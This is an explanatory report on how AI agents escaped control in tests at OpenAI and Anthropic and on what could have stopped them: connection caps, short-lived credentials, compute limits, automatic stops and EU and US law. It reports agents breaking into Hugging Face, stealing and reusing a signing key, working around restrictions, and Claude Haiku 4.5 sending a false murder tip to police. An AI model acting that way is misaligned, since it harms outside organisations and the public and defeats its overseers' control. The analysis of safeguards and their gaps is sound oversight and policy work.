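A cap on outside connections could have worked if it had been set at zero, since these agents were supposed to make none. An automatic shutdown at the first connection on 8 July would have stopped them more than three days before the break-in, without anyone having to understand the plan. The cap would have had to count the shared service's connections as well as the agents' own. A fleet-wide limit on requests to that service might have taken effect even earlier, before the agents overloaded it on 4 July. A per-agent limit would have been weaker because many agents contributed to the load.

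Short-lived credentials would probably have blocked the agents' first route into Hugging Face. If the 14 credentials they found online had lasted only an hour, most or all would have expired before an agent found them. Expiry would have helped less once the agents were inside, because they gained the ability to issue new credentials. At OpenAI, agents on 19 July used a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage. Replacing the key every day might have prevented that, provided the agents could not steal each replacement too.

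Monthly chip licences would not have helped, because the whole intrusion took less than five days. A limit on the computing each task could use is more promising. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. A tighter limit would probably have reduced the number of agents involved, but it would also have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to find the limit of the models' abilities.

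It might have been better to give the agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training models to flag tasks that appear broken or impossible, and rewarding them for stopping safely. This reduces the incentive to continue regardless of the consequences, but the company still needs a way to block agents that do so anyway.

### Anthropic's automatic stop and late discoveries

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a program that checks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the person's reaction time no longer affects how much the agent can do after detection.

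A company can let software stop single tasks on weak evidence, because a false alarm ends only one task. If the software wrongly stops one task in 1,000, a company that runs 100,000 tasks would have to look at 100 of them and run most again. Pausing a training run on 10,000 chips for an hour wastes 10,000 chip-hours, so the company can require stronger evidence before stopping a whole training run.

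The program can stop only what it detects, and Anthropic has discovered some incidents long after they happened. In July, after scanning about 141,000 records of past tests, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a separate batch of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. That batch contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January, according to SecurityWeek.

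Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

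In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A faster emergency stop would not have prevented the false tip, because the agent needed only one submission to send it. A program that looks for escape attempts might also have missed it, because filling in a public form can look like ordinary use of a website. Anthropic could have blocked the submission by letting the agent read outside pages but not send anything to them, or by giving it a copy of the site. Suspending live access has the same effect but makes the tests less realistic.

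### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This requirement sets no maximum stopping time. It also does not require the system to stop when nobody presses the button, so a company can comply by providing only a stop command.

The clause would probably not have applied to the tests at OpenAI. It covers high-risk systems, which are those used for certain purposes, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model. Even if the clause had applied, it might have changed little, because the on-call staff in June could have recommended a stop and chose not to.

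In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would deal with shutdown directly. It imposes no duties yet, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

American law can already punish a break-in. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Prosecutors won a conviction against the student who released it. A case against OpenAI might be harder to win, since the law mostly covers intentional access and the company did not tell its agents to attack anyone. A conviction would also come too late to stop an agent, though the threat of prosecution might persuade companies to stop their agents sooner.

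A legal duty to provide a way to stop AI systems would still matter, because Perez found none in about 80 percent of the AI incidents analysed. But OpenAI could already stop individual runs, though it did not yet have a quick way to find and halt them all. In June it had no rule that a serious alert must lead to a pause, and a law requiring only a stop button would not have created one.
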